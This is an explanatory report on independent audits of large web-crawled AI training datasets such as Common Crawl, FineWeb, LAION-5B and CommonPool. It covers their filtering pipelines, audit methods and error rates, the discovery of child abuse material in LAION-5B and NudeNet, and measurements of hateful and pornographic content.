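# What independent audits of large web-crawled AI training datasets have found

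## How web-crawled datasets are made and how outsiders can examine them

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which an AI model learns. Language models learn from text, and image generators learn from pictures paired with words. Both need so many examples that developers copy most of them from public web pages. Some of these datasets are open, meaning that people outside the project can obtain them. Academics, reporters and child-protection organisations have examined several open datasets, and what they could find in each depended heavily on how its developers had built it.

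### Common Crawl

Most open collections start with data from Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit. Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded it in 2007 to give researchers and small firms the kind of web data that only large search companies held. Its crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves their code, has run since 2008, and anyone can download the results.

Common Crawl holds only a sample of the web, though people often say it holds all of it. For *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) interviewed its staff on behalf of the Mozilla Foundation. Each monthly crawl takes in three to five billion addresses from a master list, which is itself only a sample of the web and held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023. The software ranks domains by harmonic centrality, which is roughly the sum of 1/*d* over all other domains, where *d* is the number of links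 separating each one from the domain being ranked. The crawl includes more pages from heavily linked domains and may include none from obscure ones. Some sites, including Facebook and the *New York Times*, tell the crawler not to visit most of their pages.

Common Crawl also deliberately keeps hate speech in its data so that researchers can study it, and leaves cleaning to whoever uses the data. At least 30 of the 47 text-generating models that Baack reviewed, all published between 2019 and October 2023, were trained on a filtered version of it.

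### The route of a page of text

The company Hugging Face documented in unusual detail how it made FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started with the raw code of each page and ran a program designed to keep the main text, such as a recipe, and discard navigation menus. They then removed pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of adult sites, pages that a language classifier scored below 0.65 for English, and pages that failed rules about repetition and text quality. About 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) remained from 96 crawls.

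The FineWeb team then removed duplicates, because the same recipe may appear on twenty sites. They split each page into overlapping runs of five words and computed 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. They treated two pages as duplicates if all eight fingerprints matched in any one group, and kept only one page from each cluster of duplicates. If *s* is the share of five-word runs that two pages have in common, the chance of catching the pair is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% for pages that share three-quarters of their runs and about 5% for pages that share half.

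The FineWeb team first deduplicated the text across all 96 crawls at once. In a crawl from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine-tenths that was removed, with more advertisements and strings of keywords. The team then deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. A page that Common Crawl saved in many different months can therefore appear in FineWeb many times, so an auditor who counts occurrences of a phrase may count the same page more than once.

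The last filters remove pages based on how their text is laid out. One drops any page on which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, and another drops pages made up mostly of very short lines. A recipe that is little more than a list of ingredients could easily fail both. The team chose these rules by training small models on data with and without each one and comparing the models' test scores. "Quality" here means whatever raises those scores, and a page can pass every rule and still contain hateful or private material. Before release, the team masked email addresses and public IP addresses, which identify machines on the internet. The finished corpus has 15 trillion tokens.

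FineWeb-Edu adds one more filter, for educational value. The language model Llama 3 graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller classifier learned to predict those grades. Only pages scoring at least 3 stayed in the dataset, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

### The route of a picture

Common Crawl mostly saves a web page's code, not its images. The code contains the address of each image and often an alt-text, a short description that screen-reading software can read aloud to blind visitors. The address and alt-text together make an image-text pair.

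The German nonprofit LAION built its datasets from pairs of images and their alt-texts. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *LAION-5B*. They sorted the alt-texts into English, other languages and no detectable language, downloaded the images, and discarded texts under five characters and image files under five kilobytes. They then used OpenAI's CLIP model to measure how well each image matched its text. CLIP converts the image and the text into two long lists of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between the lists measures the match. They kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and all other pairs that scored at least 0.26, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion images.

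Setting a minimum score for how well a caption matches its image favours sites whose captions plainly name what is in the picture. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* traced nearly 155 million image-caption pairs in LAION-5B, about one in forty, to Pinterest, and another 140 million to the shop platform Shopify. LAION left most sexual or otherwise offensive images in the dataset with a warning score, so that users could decide whether to exclude them. It tried to filter out illegal material but did not catch all of it.

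The builders of CommonPool, part of a research project named DataComp, left out the CLIP step because they wanted other people to compete at filtering. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) reports that they started with about 88 billion candidate pairs, tried to download 40 billion and got 16.8 billion. They removed about 19% of these for sexual or toxic content. They then removed near-duplicates of images in the project's own tests, which left 13.1 billion pairs, and randomly selected 12.8 billion of those for the final dataset. The download software blurs faces by default, though *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) notes that users can switch this off.

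### Why the release is a table of addresses

Both projects publish tables of links rather than the pictures themselves. Each row holds an image's address, its alt-text and some scores, and anyone who wants the pictures must download them from the original sites. LAION's *Questions, answered* describes the datasets as "simply indexes to the internet" and says that the organisation discarded the photographs after scoring them. The reason looks mainly legal. LAION relies on European and German exemptions that allow research organisations to mine text and data, and a table of links contains no photographs that a copyright holder could demand back.

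Links stop working over time, so two teams auditing the same dataset a year apart have different sets of pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a copy of an earlier LAION dataset, collected in September 2022, that had recovered 90.7% of the image-text pairs. A site's owner can also put a new picture at an old address, which is why the CommonPool table includes a fingerprint of each original file.

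Once others have downloaded a dataset, its makers cannot recall those copies. LAION offers to delete a person's entry from the copies it controls, but not from old versions that circulate elsewhere. Hong and colleagues found that users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times.

### The main open corpora

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is the oldest of the large text collections in this report. Google researchers made it from a single April 2019 web crawl, keeping only lines that ended in punctuation and only pages that a classifier rated at least 99% likely to be English. They also dropped any page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. They published the scripts for building the corpus but not the text, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and posted a copy,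 which made C4 openly available in practice.

| Corpus | Maker and date | Size | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google, 2019 | 156 billion tokens | T5, Switch Transformer |
| LAION-400M | LAION, 2021 | about 400 million pairs | Imagen |
| LAION-5B | LAION, 2022 | 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion English (LAION-2B-en) | Stable Diffusion, Midjourney |
| CommonPool | DataComp, 2023 | 12.8 billion pairs | DataComp's own CLIP models |
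| FineWeb | Hugging Face, 2024 | 15 trillion tokens | its makers' test models |

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, after a Stanford researcher reported links to child sexual abuse material, and replaced it in August 2024 with Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of 5.5 billion pairs (LAION, 2024). FineWeb-2, a multilingual counterpart to FineWeb, came out in 2025. Other open text corpora drawn wholly or partly from Common Crawl include The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma.

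The last column is surely incomplete. Companies often keep their training data secret, and CommonPool's licence permits commercial use even though its makers asked people to use it only for research.

### Who does the examining

This line of work started with 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that did not come from Common Crawl. Researchers at MIT and New York University assembled it in the 2000s by collecting search-engine results for nouns in WordNet, an English lexical database. WordNet includes slurs, so the dataset did too. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) counted the images filed under racist and misogynistic terms. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported nearly 2,000 under the N-word alone.

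The dataset had been in use for more than a decade when its makers withdrew it, within days of The Register contacting MIT about the audit. They apologised and asked everyone to delete their copies. Their statement, reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), conceded that manual inspection "will not guarantee that offensive images can be completely removed", because the pictures were only 32 pixels square and there were too many of them. Size is an even greater obstacle to inspecting LAION-5B by hand, since it is more than seventy times as large.

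The field is small, and auditors differ in how independent they are of the people who build the datasets. Prabhu and Birhane had not built the dataset they examined and did not answer to the people who had. Hong and colleagues, however, work mostly at the University of Washington, where several of CommonPool's makers also work. Gabriel Ilharco helped to document C4 as an outsider and later helped to build CommonPool, and Margaret Mitchell worked on the same C4 study and later on FineWeb. These ties do not discredit the findings.

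Outsiders also differ in what they can contribute. Reporters can make an institution respond, as The Register did. Child-protection bodies such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation hold lists of known illegal files that few others are allowed to hold. In 2024 they lent such lists to LAION, which checked its own dataset against them. Builders of rival datasets have the computers and skill to run large tests. Penedo and colleagues, for example, tested C4's filters separately and in combination, though their aim was to improve FineWeb rather than to find harm.

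### Methods and their errors

Auditors use seven main methods, often in combination.

- Hash matching compares a short fingerprint of each file with fingerprints of known illegal files, so that nobody need view the image.
- A classifier, itself a trained model, scores every item for some property such as nudity or hatefulness.
- Keyword search finds the documents or captions that contain a given word or pattern.
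- In hand reading, people go through a sample and record what they see.
- Source tracing follows items back to the websites they came from and the terms those sites set.
- Re-running a filter on the unfiltered data recovers the discarded pile, which an auditor can compare with what the filter kept.
- Training models on altered data, with some content removed or added, tests whether that content changes how a model behaves.

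Prabhu and Birhane combined these methods in their audit of ImageNet, another large image collection. They used classifiers to narrow more than a million pictures to a few suspicious categories, then checked those by hand and found 62 images they judged misogynistic, including pornography and pictures taken up women's skirts.

Every automatic tool makes some false positives, which are items it flags wrongly, and some false negatives, which are items it should have flagged but missed. Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of items that should have been flagged that the tool caught. Hong and colleagues report that in the CommonPool makers' own test, the face detector had a precision of about 76% and a recall of about 91%. This means that about 24 of every 100 "faces" it flagged were something else, and it missed about 9 of every 100 real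 ones.

When the content being searched for is rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if its error rate is low. A classifier that wrongly flagged only one harmless image in a thousand would raise nearly six million false alarms on LAION-5B. If the dataset held a few thousand illegal images, almost every flag would be wrong. Hash matching has very few false positives, but it cannot find a file that nobody has listed.

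Sampling error is a separate problem that comes from checking only some of the items, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Girrbach and colleagues had a person check 200 images on which software had drawn boxes around people, and the boxes were right in 82.5% of them, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Small samples are especially poor at showing that something is absent. An auditor who reads 1,000 random pairs from CommonPool and finds no passport can say, with 95% confidence, only that passports appear in less than about 3 in 1,000 pairs, which would still allow some 38 million of them in the full dataset.

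Measurement error comes from the instrument, so a bigger sample does not reduce it. Prabhu and Birhane ran two programs over the same ImageNet training images. One counted 132,201 people and the other 97,678.

Sometimes there is no correct answer to check labels against, so auditors measure how well raters agree. Girrbach and colleagues used software to draw about 277 million boxes around people in images. They excluded boxes with a side under 30 pixels as too small to judge, then labelled apparent race or ethnicity in all of the nearly 200 million that remained, so there is little sampling error. They checked the labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.638 between the program and the human annotators, and 0.654 between the two humans.

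## Matching images against lists of known child abuse material

Auditors mostly cannot check a program's labels for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by looking at the images, as they usually can with other content, because possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries and each viewing harms the child again. Before December 2023, LAION-5B users had shared worrying captions and anecdotes, but nobody had measured how much illegal material the dataset linked to.

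In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel measured child abuse material in AI training data without anyone at Stanford viewing the images. Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied the abuse of online services. He relied mainly on hash matching against child-protection bodies' lists of known illegal images.

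### How the Stanford search worked

The project began in September 2023 with a tip from another researcher, who had seen suspicious keywords in the dataset's captions (Fortune, 2023). In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel said that the researcher had tried and failed to get anyone to act. Thiel's team ran a first batch of links through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service for recognising listed images, and got no matches.

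PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints of how a picture looks. Programs of this kind typically shrink the picture, discard its colour and record how brightness changes from one patch to the next. A resized or lower-quality copy therefore gets nearly the same fingerprint as the original, and the program reports a match if the two fingerprints are similar enough. The Stanford team sent PhotoDNA only the links, and Microsoft's computers fetched the pictures, so none passed through Stanford's machines.

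Checking all of LAION-5B at the service's default rate of about five links a second would have taken 37 years, so the team started with the images that LAION's own scores rated most likely to be unsafe. This produced 27 PhotoDNA matches in the first segment of the dataset's multilingual part, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

The team sent the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff may legally view such images. The staff removed false matches and marked pictures in which they could not judge the person's age. The next step used the confirmed images as starting points for a search, so a false match among them would have led to more unrelated pictures.

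The team next ran a nearest-neighbour search. CLIP gives pictures of similar things similar lists of numbers, so for each confirmed image the team looked up the images with the closest lists. Unlike PhotoDNA, which finds copies of one photograph, this search finds different photographs with a similar theme. It produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, many of which the unsafe score alone had not ranked near the top, and the team ran these through PhotoDNA too.

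To look for abuse images that are not on any list, the team ran candidates that PhotoDNA had not matched through a classifier from Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, in a temporary cloud system. Only the highest-scoring images went to the Canadian Centre.

The last method used cryptographic hashes, which identify exact copies of a file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so this method misses altered copies. It was fast, however, because the team could compare two lists of hashes without visiting any links. LAION's data already included such hashes, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of abuse images in the United States, gave the team access to its own list.

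### Why the totals are minimums

The team found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. The validated count is more reliable, but the true number is almost certainly higher.

About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as everything else, there would originally have been about 1,440 of them, compared with the 1,008 still live. Abuse images have probably disappeared faster, since hotlines work to have them taken down. Developers who downloaded LAION-5B soon after its release may therefore hold images that Thiel could not check.

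Matching also misses abuse images that are not on the lists. Thorn's classifier could find some of these, but only among the candidates it was given. Thiel also found many intimate pictures that were probably published without consent, and in some of them it was unclear whether the person was an adult.

The perceptual search also covered only a small part of the dataset. Most of the CSAM the team found had an unsafe score above 90%, at least partly because the team searched high-scoring images most thoroughly. The result therefore doesn't show that little CSAM remained among lower-scoring images.

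The 3,226 figure has all the same gaps, which make it too low, but it may also include legal images, because PhotoDNA occasionally matches an innocent picture and classifiers flag them more often. The figure is a minimum only if most of the suspected images were in fact abuse material. Thiel told Hendrix that his gut feeling was that the problem could be two to five times as large as what the team had found.

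Many of the images came from ordinary websites. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* mentions mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. Large platforms scan for listed images, but usually only when a user uploads one. Thiel guessed that much of the material was posted before the platform began scanning, or before anyone had added the image to a list.

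### Why random sampling cannot settle the question

For material this rare, inspecting a random sample hardly works. If LAION-5B contained 1,008 abuse images among its 5.85 billion, that would be one in 5.8 million. A random sample of a million images would contain 0.17 of them on average, and the chance that it contained none would be

(1 − 1/5,800,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 84%.

Even if all 3,226 suspected images were child abuse material, a random sample of a million images from the dataset would contain none of them 58% of the time. Finding nothing illegal in such a sample is therefore weak evidence that the dataset contains no such images.

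At the validated rate, a random sample would need about 17 million images to have a 95% chance of including even one abuse image. Estimating the total to within 20% would require finding roughly 100 such images, which would take a sample of about 580 million, a tenth of the dataset.

Thiel's team found matches among hundreds of thousands of images because it had selected images that were likely to match. A random sample of the same size would probably have contained none. Because the team selected the images this way, the share of matches among them can't be used to estimate the share among the billions of images it did not select, so Thiel could only guess at the total for the whole dataset.

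### What the count cannot tell us about models

Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of LAION-5B. Anyone who downloaded those parts for training very likely downloaded some abuse images with them. Nobody can tell from the count how much those images changed what the model can produce.

In a case study that Partnership on AI (2024) published, Thorn called Stable Diffusion 1.5 a uniquely high risk because its training data contained CSAM, and also because it contained both explicit images of adults and harmless images of children. Image generators are good at combining things they have learned separately, so the second cause might be enough to explain the model's ability to produce CSAM without the first. Thiel gave Hendrix a similar explanation of how the models had gained this ability, and said that researchers still needed to study how the CSAM in the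 training data had affected Stable Diffusion 1.5.

If the abuse images themselves were the main cause, removing a few thousand links before training would largely fix the problem. If the cause was the combination of explicit pictures and pictures of children, developers would have to avoid training the same model on both, which would mean removing many millions of legal images. Thiel had at first hoped to find and remove the links, but came to favour changes on the larger scale.

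### LAION's response

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and the older LAION-400M the day before Stanford published the report. In its first statement, LAION (2023) stressed that its datasets contained links and no images, and that it had filtered out illegal content with its own tools before release. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of any such data.

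Thiel thought that LAION had made a real attempt to filter the dataset but had done it badly. LAION had used a model to judge how well images matched words for things it did not want. One of the words was "underaged", a legal category that this kind of model has not learned to recognise. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every listed image if it had asked a child-protection organisation for help while building the dataset.

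LAION learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. People who find a security flaw normally tell the organisation responsible first, so that it can fix the flaw before others exploit it, and LAION argued that Stanford should have done the same. The objection seems fair, because an earlier warning would have let LAION take the links offline sooner.

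If LAION had deleted only the links to suspected child abuse images, anyone with an old copy of the table could have found those links by comparing it with the new version. LAION therefore removed many other rows at the same time. For the main version of Re-LAION-5B, released in August 2024, it also dropped images that had both an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the caption. It removed about 65 million rows, and roughly one in 29,000 of them contained a suspected link. A second, stricter version leaves out about 176 million rows and most of the sexual content.

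LAION identified 2,236 suspected links by comparing hashes from three sources with exact hashes of the images in LAION-5B. It had computed the image hashes in early 2023 to stop people from replacing the pictures at old addresses. These hashes can be checked even when a link is dead, whereas PhotoDNA requires fetching the picture.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
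| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches from each source add up to 2,861, more than LAION's total of 2,236, presumably because some links appear under more than one source. LAION calls its total a strict upper bound on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners. It says many of the links are probably dead, and concludes that its total refutes claims of "many thousands" of such links.

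LAION's own numbers do not support so strong a conclusion. The two child-protection bodies' lists, with more than 16 million hashes between them, account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links. LAION found at least 1,089 links, nearly half, only because Thiel had supplied hashes from the Stanford search. Some of these may have been altered copies of listed images, which exact hashes miss, and others may have been images that nobody had listed. Either way, matching against the two bodies' lists did not find them, and there is no reason to think that Thiel's partial search found all the rest. LAION has shown that few files in the dataset exactly match a listed one, but it has not established a maximum number of abuse images.

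About 1,400 of Thiel's 3,114 hashes matched nothing in LAION's records, and LAION does not explain why. Some could have failed to match because websites recompressed the images after LAION hashed them, which would have changed the files.

The two sides ended up largely agreeing on what dataset builders should do. LAION now says that automatic filters alone are not reliable enough, and recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web get hash lists from child-protection organisations. The dataset was unavailable to researchers for eight months, but the cleaned version is probably much safer than the one it replaced.

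Stanford had recommended that developers retire models trained on the old version and stop distributing them where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) relays a report that Runway, a company that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, took that model down from the sharing site Hugging Face. By then, Thiel estimated, people had built thousands of other models on top of it. In late 2024, Thorn still described such models as the most popular means of generating abuse images in dark-web communities devoted to those images.

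### The NudeNet dataset

In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced a similar finding in NudeNet, a much smaller dataset that researchers use to train programs that detect nudity. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult sites. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that the charity knew or suspected were abusive or otherwise harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 of them showed known or identified victims.

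The charity did this entire audit itself. It combined image matching with manual review, which university teams generally cannot do. It did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so this total is also a minimum.

The rate is about one image in 1,000, thousands of times higher than the validated rate in LAION-5B. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Canadian total includes suspected images and a wider range of harmful material. Still, so large a difference is probably due partly to the sources. People who collect explicit pictures from adult sites and social media without checking ages are far more likely to pick up abuse images than people who collect pictures of everything. Sampling would have worked at this rate, since around 3,000 random images would have had a 95% chance of including at least one image from the Canadian total.

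Anyone had been able to download NudeNet from the site Academic Torrents since June 2019. The images that the Canadian Centre identified are no longer available there, following a removal notice, but this does not affect copies downloaded in the previous six years or models already trained on them. The Canadian Centre found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used the dataset, or had used a classifier trained on it. Of 50 that it looked at more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model.

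### Classifiers for images that nobody has listed

Detecting new abuse images, including AI-generated ones, requires a classifier, and Tech Policy Press describes two ways to build one. Developers can train it on real abuse images, which very few organisations are legally allowed to hold. Or they can combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age. This avoids the legal problem but can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or there is no obvious nudity.

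OpenAI released a classifier of the first sort in November 2026. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and test it on images from past cases. OpenAI also published a model card, which describes how the classifier works and how well it performs. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by the safety-tools organisation ROOST, calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. The card is useful to auditors mainly because it contains error rates.

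In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the model card showing that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If real images resemble the test set, an auditor who relied on this classifier would undercount abuse images of Black children more than those of other groups. ROOST adds that the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

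We cannot tell whether rival products do better, because their makers publish no comparable figures. For that reason, Rodriguez and colleagues give OpenAI credit for the disclosure. They are not entirely disinterested, since one of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, which offers the new classifier through its own review software. Their argument still holds, because companies have little reason to publish unflattering numbers if the first to do so takes all the criticism.

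The new classifier seems to be a clear improvement on OpenAI's previous tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be right. At fal, one of the companies that tried it early, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM.

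On a web-crawled dataset, the share of correct flags would probably be lower than 72%, because abuse images may be far rarer there than among the pictures that people upload or generate. If LAION-5B contained 1,008 abuse images, a classifier that caught 85% of them would find 857. For 72% of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 333 of the dataset's other images, or one in 18 million. OpenAI cautions in the model card that precision on real traffic can be very different from precision in a test.

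In an audit, a classifier is more useful for deciding which images a reviewer should see first than for counting abuse images. Thiel used Thorn's classifier this way in 2023. OpenAI's classifier is free, but only for approved organisations that can review what it flags and report it to NCMEC. A university team that wanted to run it on an open dataset would probably need a partner like the Canadian Centre to review the results.

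## Searching and classifying content for hate and pornography

Thiel could compare files with lists that child-protection bodies had already checked. Nobody keeps an equivalent list of hateful texts, and most pornography is legal, so auditors must first decide what counts as either. They then search for particular words or run a classifier. Their results range from a fraction of a percent to nearly a fifth, and much of that spread comes from the definitions and tools they chose.

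### Pornography in LAION-400M

LAION released LAION-400M in 2021 with a search page that used CLIP to find the pictures that best matched a typed word. Users soon complained that harmless words brought up pornography. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched for words such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother). All of these searches returned images from pornographic sites, as did searches for "big" and "small". Some of the images they found showed rape.

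These searches proved the images were in the dataset but did not show how common they were. If CLIP associates "Latina" with pornography, the page will show pornography first even when most pictures with that caption are innocent. The three researchers therefore downloaded the whole table of 413,871,335 rows and found every caption containing "Latina", "nun" or "desi", a word for South Asian people and things. They then counted how many of those rows also had one of seven strings, including "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult", in the caption or the address.

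| Word | Captions | With a listed string | Of those, marked unsafe or "unsure" by LAION's image tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 2,455 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 1,136 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 6,642 |

LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the dataset was unsafe. However, the string test is crude. A program that matches parts of words would count many innocent addresses, because "photo" and "hotel" both contain "hot". The audit also gives no comparison rate for captions in general. LAION's tool rated most of the "desi" rows as unlikely to be unsafe. The researchers took this as a sign that the tool was unreliable, but the string test could equally have been at fault. Counting only the rows that both methods flagged lowers the rates to about 7% for "desi", 7% for "nun" and 18% for "Latina". Some of the images rated "unsure" may also be harmless.

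The same audit showed how LAION's CLIP filter could favour a demeaning caption over an accurate one. CLIP gave a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins a score of 0.28 with a caption calling her an astronaut, and 0.31 with one calling her a smiling housewife. LAION-400M kept pairs that scored at least 0.3, so only the second would have passed. The researchers chose this example to show that this can happen, so it isn't evidence of how often it does.

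The audit affected Google, which had trained its image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, report that Google decided not to release Imagen in 2022 after "an audit of the database" found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. They do not name the auditors, but the Google team's paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), cites Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe for these findings. The findings therefore come from the same audit, not from a separate one by Google.

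### The Hate Content Rate

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, examined captions instead of pictures. They took 100,000 rows from each file of LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, for totals of 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions. They used pysentimiento, a free language toolkit, to give each caption three scores from 0 to 1, for hatefulness, targeting of a particular group, and aggression.

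They defined the Hate Content Rate as the percentage of captions that score above a threshold *t*:

HCR(*t*) = 100 × (captions scoring above *t*) / (captions sampled)

In the main version, a caption counts if any of its three scores is above 0.5. The rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en, which works out to about 1.2 million and 8 million captions in the full datasets.

The rate in the larger dataset is about 15% higher, or 46 more captions in every 100,000. The paper reports an increase of nearly 12%, a cautious figure based on the low end of the larger dataset's margin of error and the high end of the smaller one's. The larger dataset also had the higher rate at every threshold, so the difference is almost certainly not due to sampling chance.

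Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse, which goes further than their evidence. A comparison of two datasets can show that the larger one has proportionally more hateful captions, but it can't establish a general law. Size alone cannot raise the rate, since 400 million pairs drawn at random from LAION-2B-en would have about the same rate as the whole, so LAION must have collected the additional pairs differently. The researchers suggest that it may have drawn more heavily on poor-quality parts of Common Crawl, and note that it lowered its CLIP cut-off from 0.30 to 0.28. LAION's tables include each pair's CLIP score, so anyone with a copy could test the effect of the lower cut-off by dropping the pairs below 0.30 and recalculating the rate. In 2023, Birhane and colleagues also began to test whether models trained on the larger dataset behave worse.

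If pysentimiento wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 1,000, about a third of its flags in LAION-400M would be wrong. Birhane and colleagues say they know of no research on how its accuracy varies between topics or varieties of English, and they ask others to repeat the audit with different tools. An earlier version of the study, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), includes some captions with their scores. A joke begging someone to burn a pair of trousers scored 0.517 for aggression, and a T-shirt slogan scored 0.559 for being aimed at a group. Both count towards the main rate, though neither scored above 0.5 for hate. Such captions are probably a small part of the total, because the researchers report the same two rates when they use the hateful score alone.

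The researchers also tested whether removing unsafe pictures would remove the hateful captions. LAION recommended dropping images with an unsafe score of 0.5 or more. About 6% of the captions on those images scored above 0.5 for hate, compared with 0.24% of captions on the other images. But the other images make up nearly the whole dataset, so roughly 70% of the hateful captions would remain after filtering. Some of these remaining captions described sexual violence against women but accompanied inoffensive pictures. The researchers recommend filtering text and images together. They also want dataset makers to publish the raw scores from several detectors, so that someone training a model to illustrate children's stories can set a stricter threshold than someone generating stock photos.

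### Common Crawl and the choice of threshold

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) made an early attempt to measure hateful and sexual text in Common Crawl. They took a random 1% of the files from the late 2020 crawl and kept 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. They searched for hate speech using a list of offensive terms, a simple statistical classifier called HateSonar, and a neural network called DELIMIT. Both classifiers were trained on text from social media and web forums.

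The results from the term list depended heavily on how many listed terms a page needed before it counted:

| Listed terms on the page | Hate terms | Sexual terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 17.78% | 2.36% |
| 3 or more | 6.38% | 1.36% |
| 10 or more | 1.16% | 0.73% |

The share of "hateful" pages falls by a factor of 15 between the first row and the last, although the pages are the same. Luccioni and Viviano chose three terms as their cut-off because word lists produce many false alarms. The cut-off helps with a page that uses one ambiguous word, but a long news article about racism could still contain three slurs, and a short page of one vicious sentence might contain only one.

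The term list flagged 6.38% of the pages, DELIMIT 5.24% and HateSonar 4.02%. These similar totals are weak evidence that any one method is accurate, because the methods flagged different kinds of content. The term list picked up slurs, HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy and conspiracy theories, and many of the pages that DELIMIT flagged were pornography that described violence against particular ethnic groups.

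Luccioni and Viviano also tried a common quality filter, which scores a page by how predictable its text is to a language model trained on good writing such as Wikipedia. Three or more sexual terms appeared on 0.42% of pages in the best-scoring third, compared with 3.11% in the worst. The filter made little difference for hate speech, which can be fluently written and so will often pass. DELIMIT flagged slightly more pages in the best third than in the worst.

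### Newer measurements of web text

In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft team tried to separate pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it. They gave the language model GPT-4 Omni detailed instructions for sorting a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb into "safe", "topical" and "toxic". For example, an article on preventing suicide is topical, while a page that romanticises methods of suicide is toxic.

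| Corpus | Toxic, all kinds | Toxic: sexual | Toxic: hate and violence | Topical: hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

The last two columns show how much the definition of "hateful" matters. A tool that counted reports about extremist groups along with the groups' own propaganda would put hate and violence at about 3.8% of FineWeb, more than ten times the toxic share alone. This may partly explain why Luccioni and Viviano's rates for Common Crawl are so much higher than the 0.2% here, though the two teams sampled the crawl separately, and Mendu and colleagues could also have missed a good deal of hateful content.

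FineWeb contains nearly as much toxic text as unfiltered Common Crawl. It has less sexual material, but more text about self-harm, extreme dieting and drug abuse (1.6% compared with 0.9%). This may be partly because quality filters remove many shopping pages, which increases the share of everything that remains.

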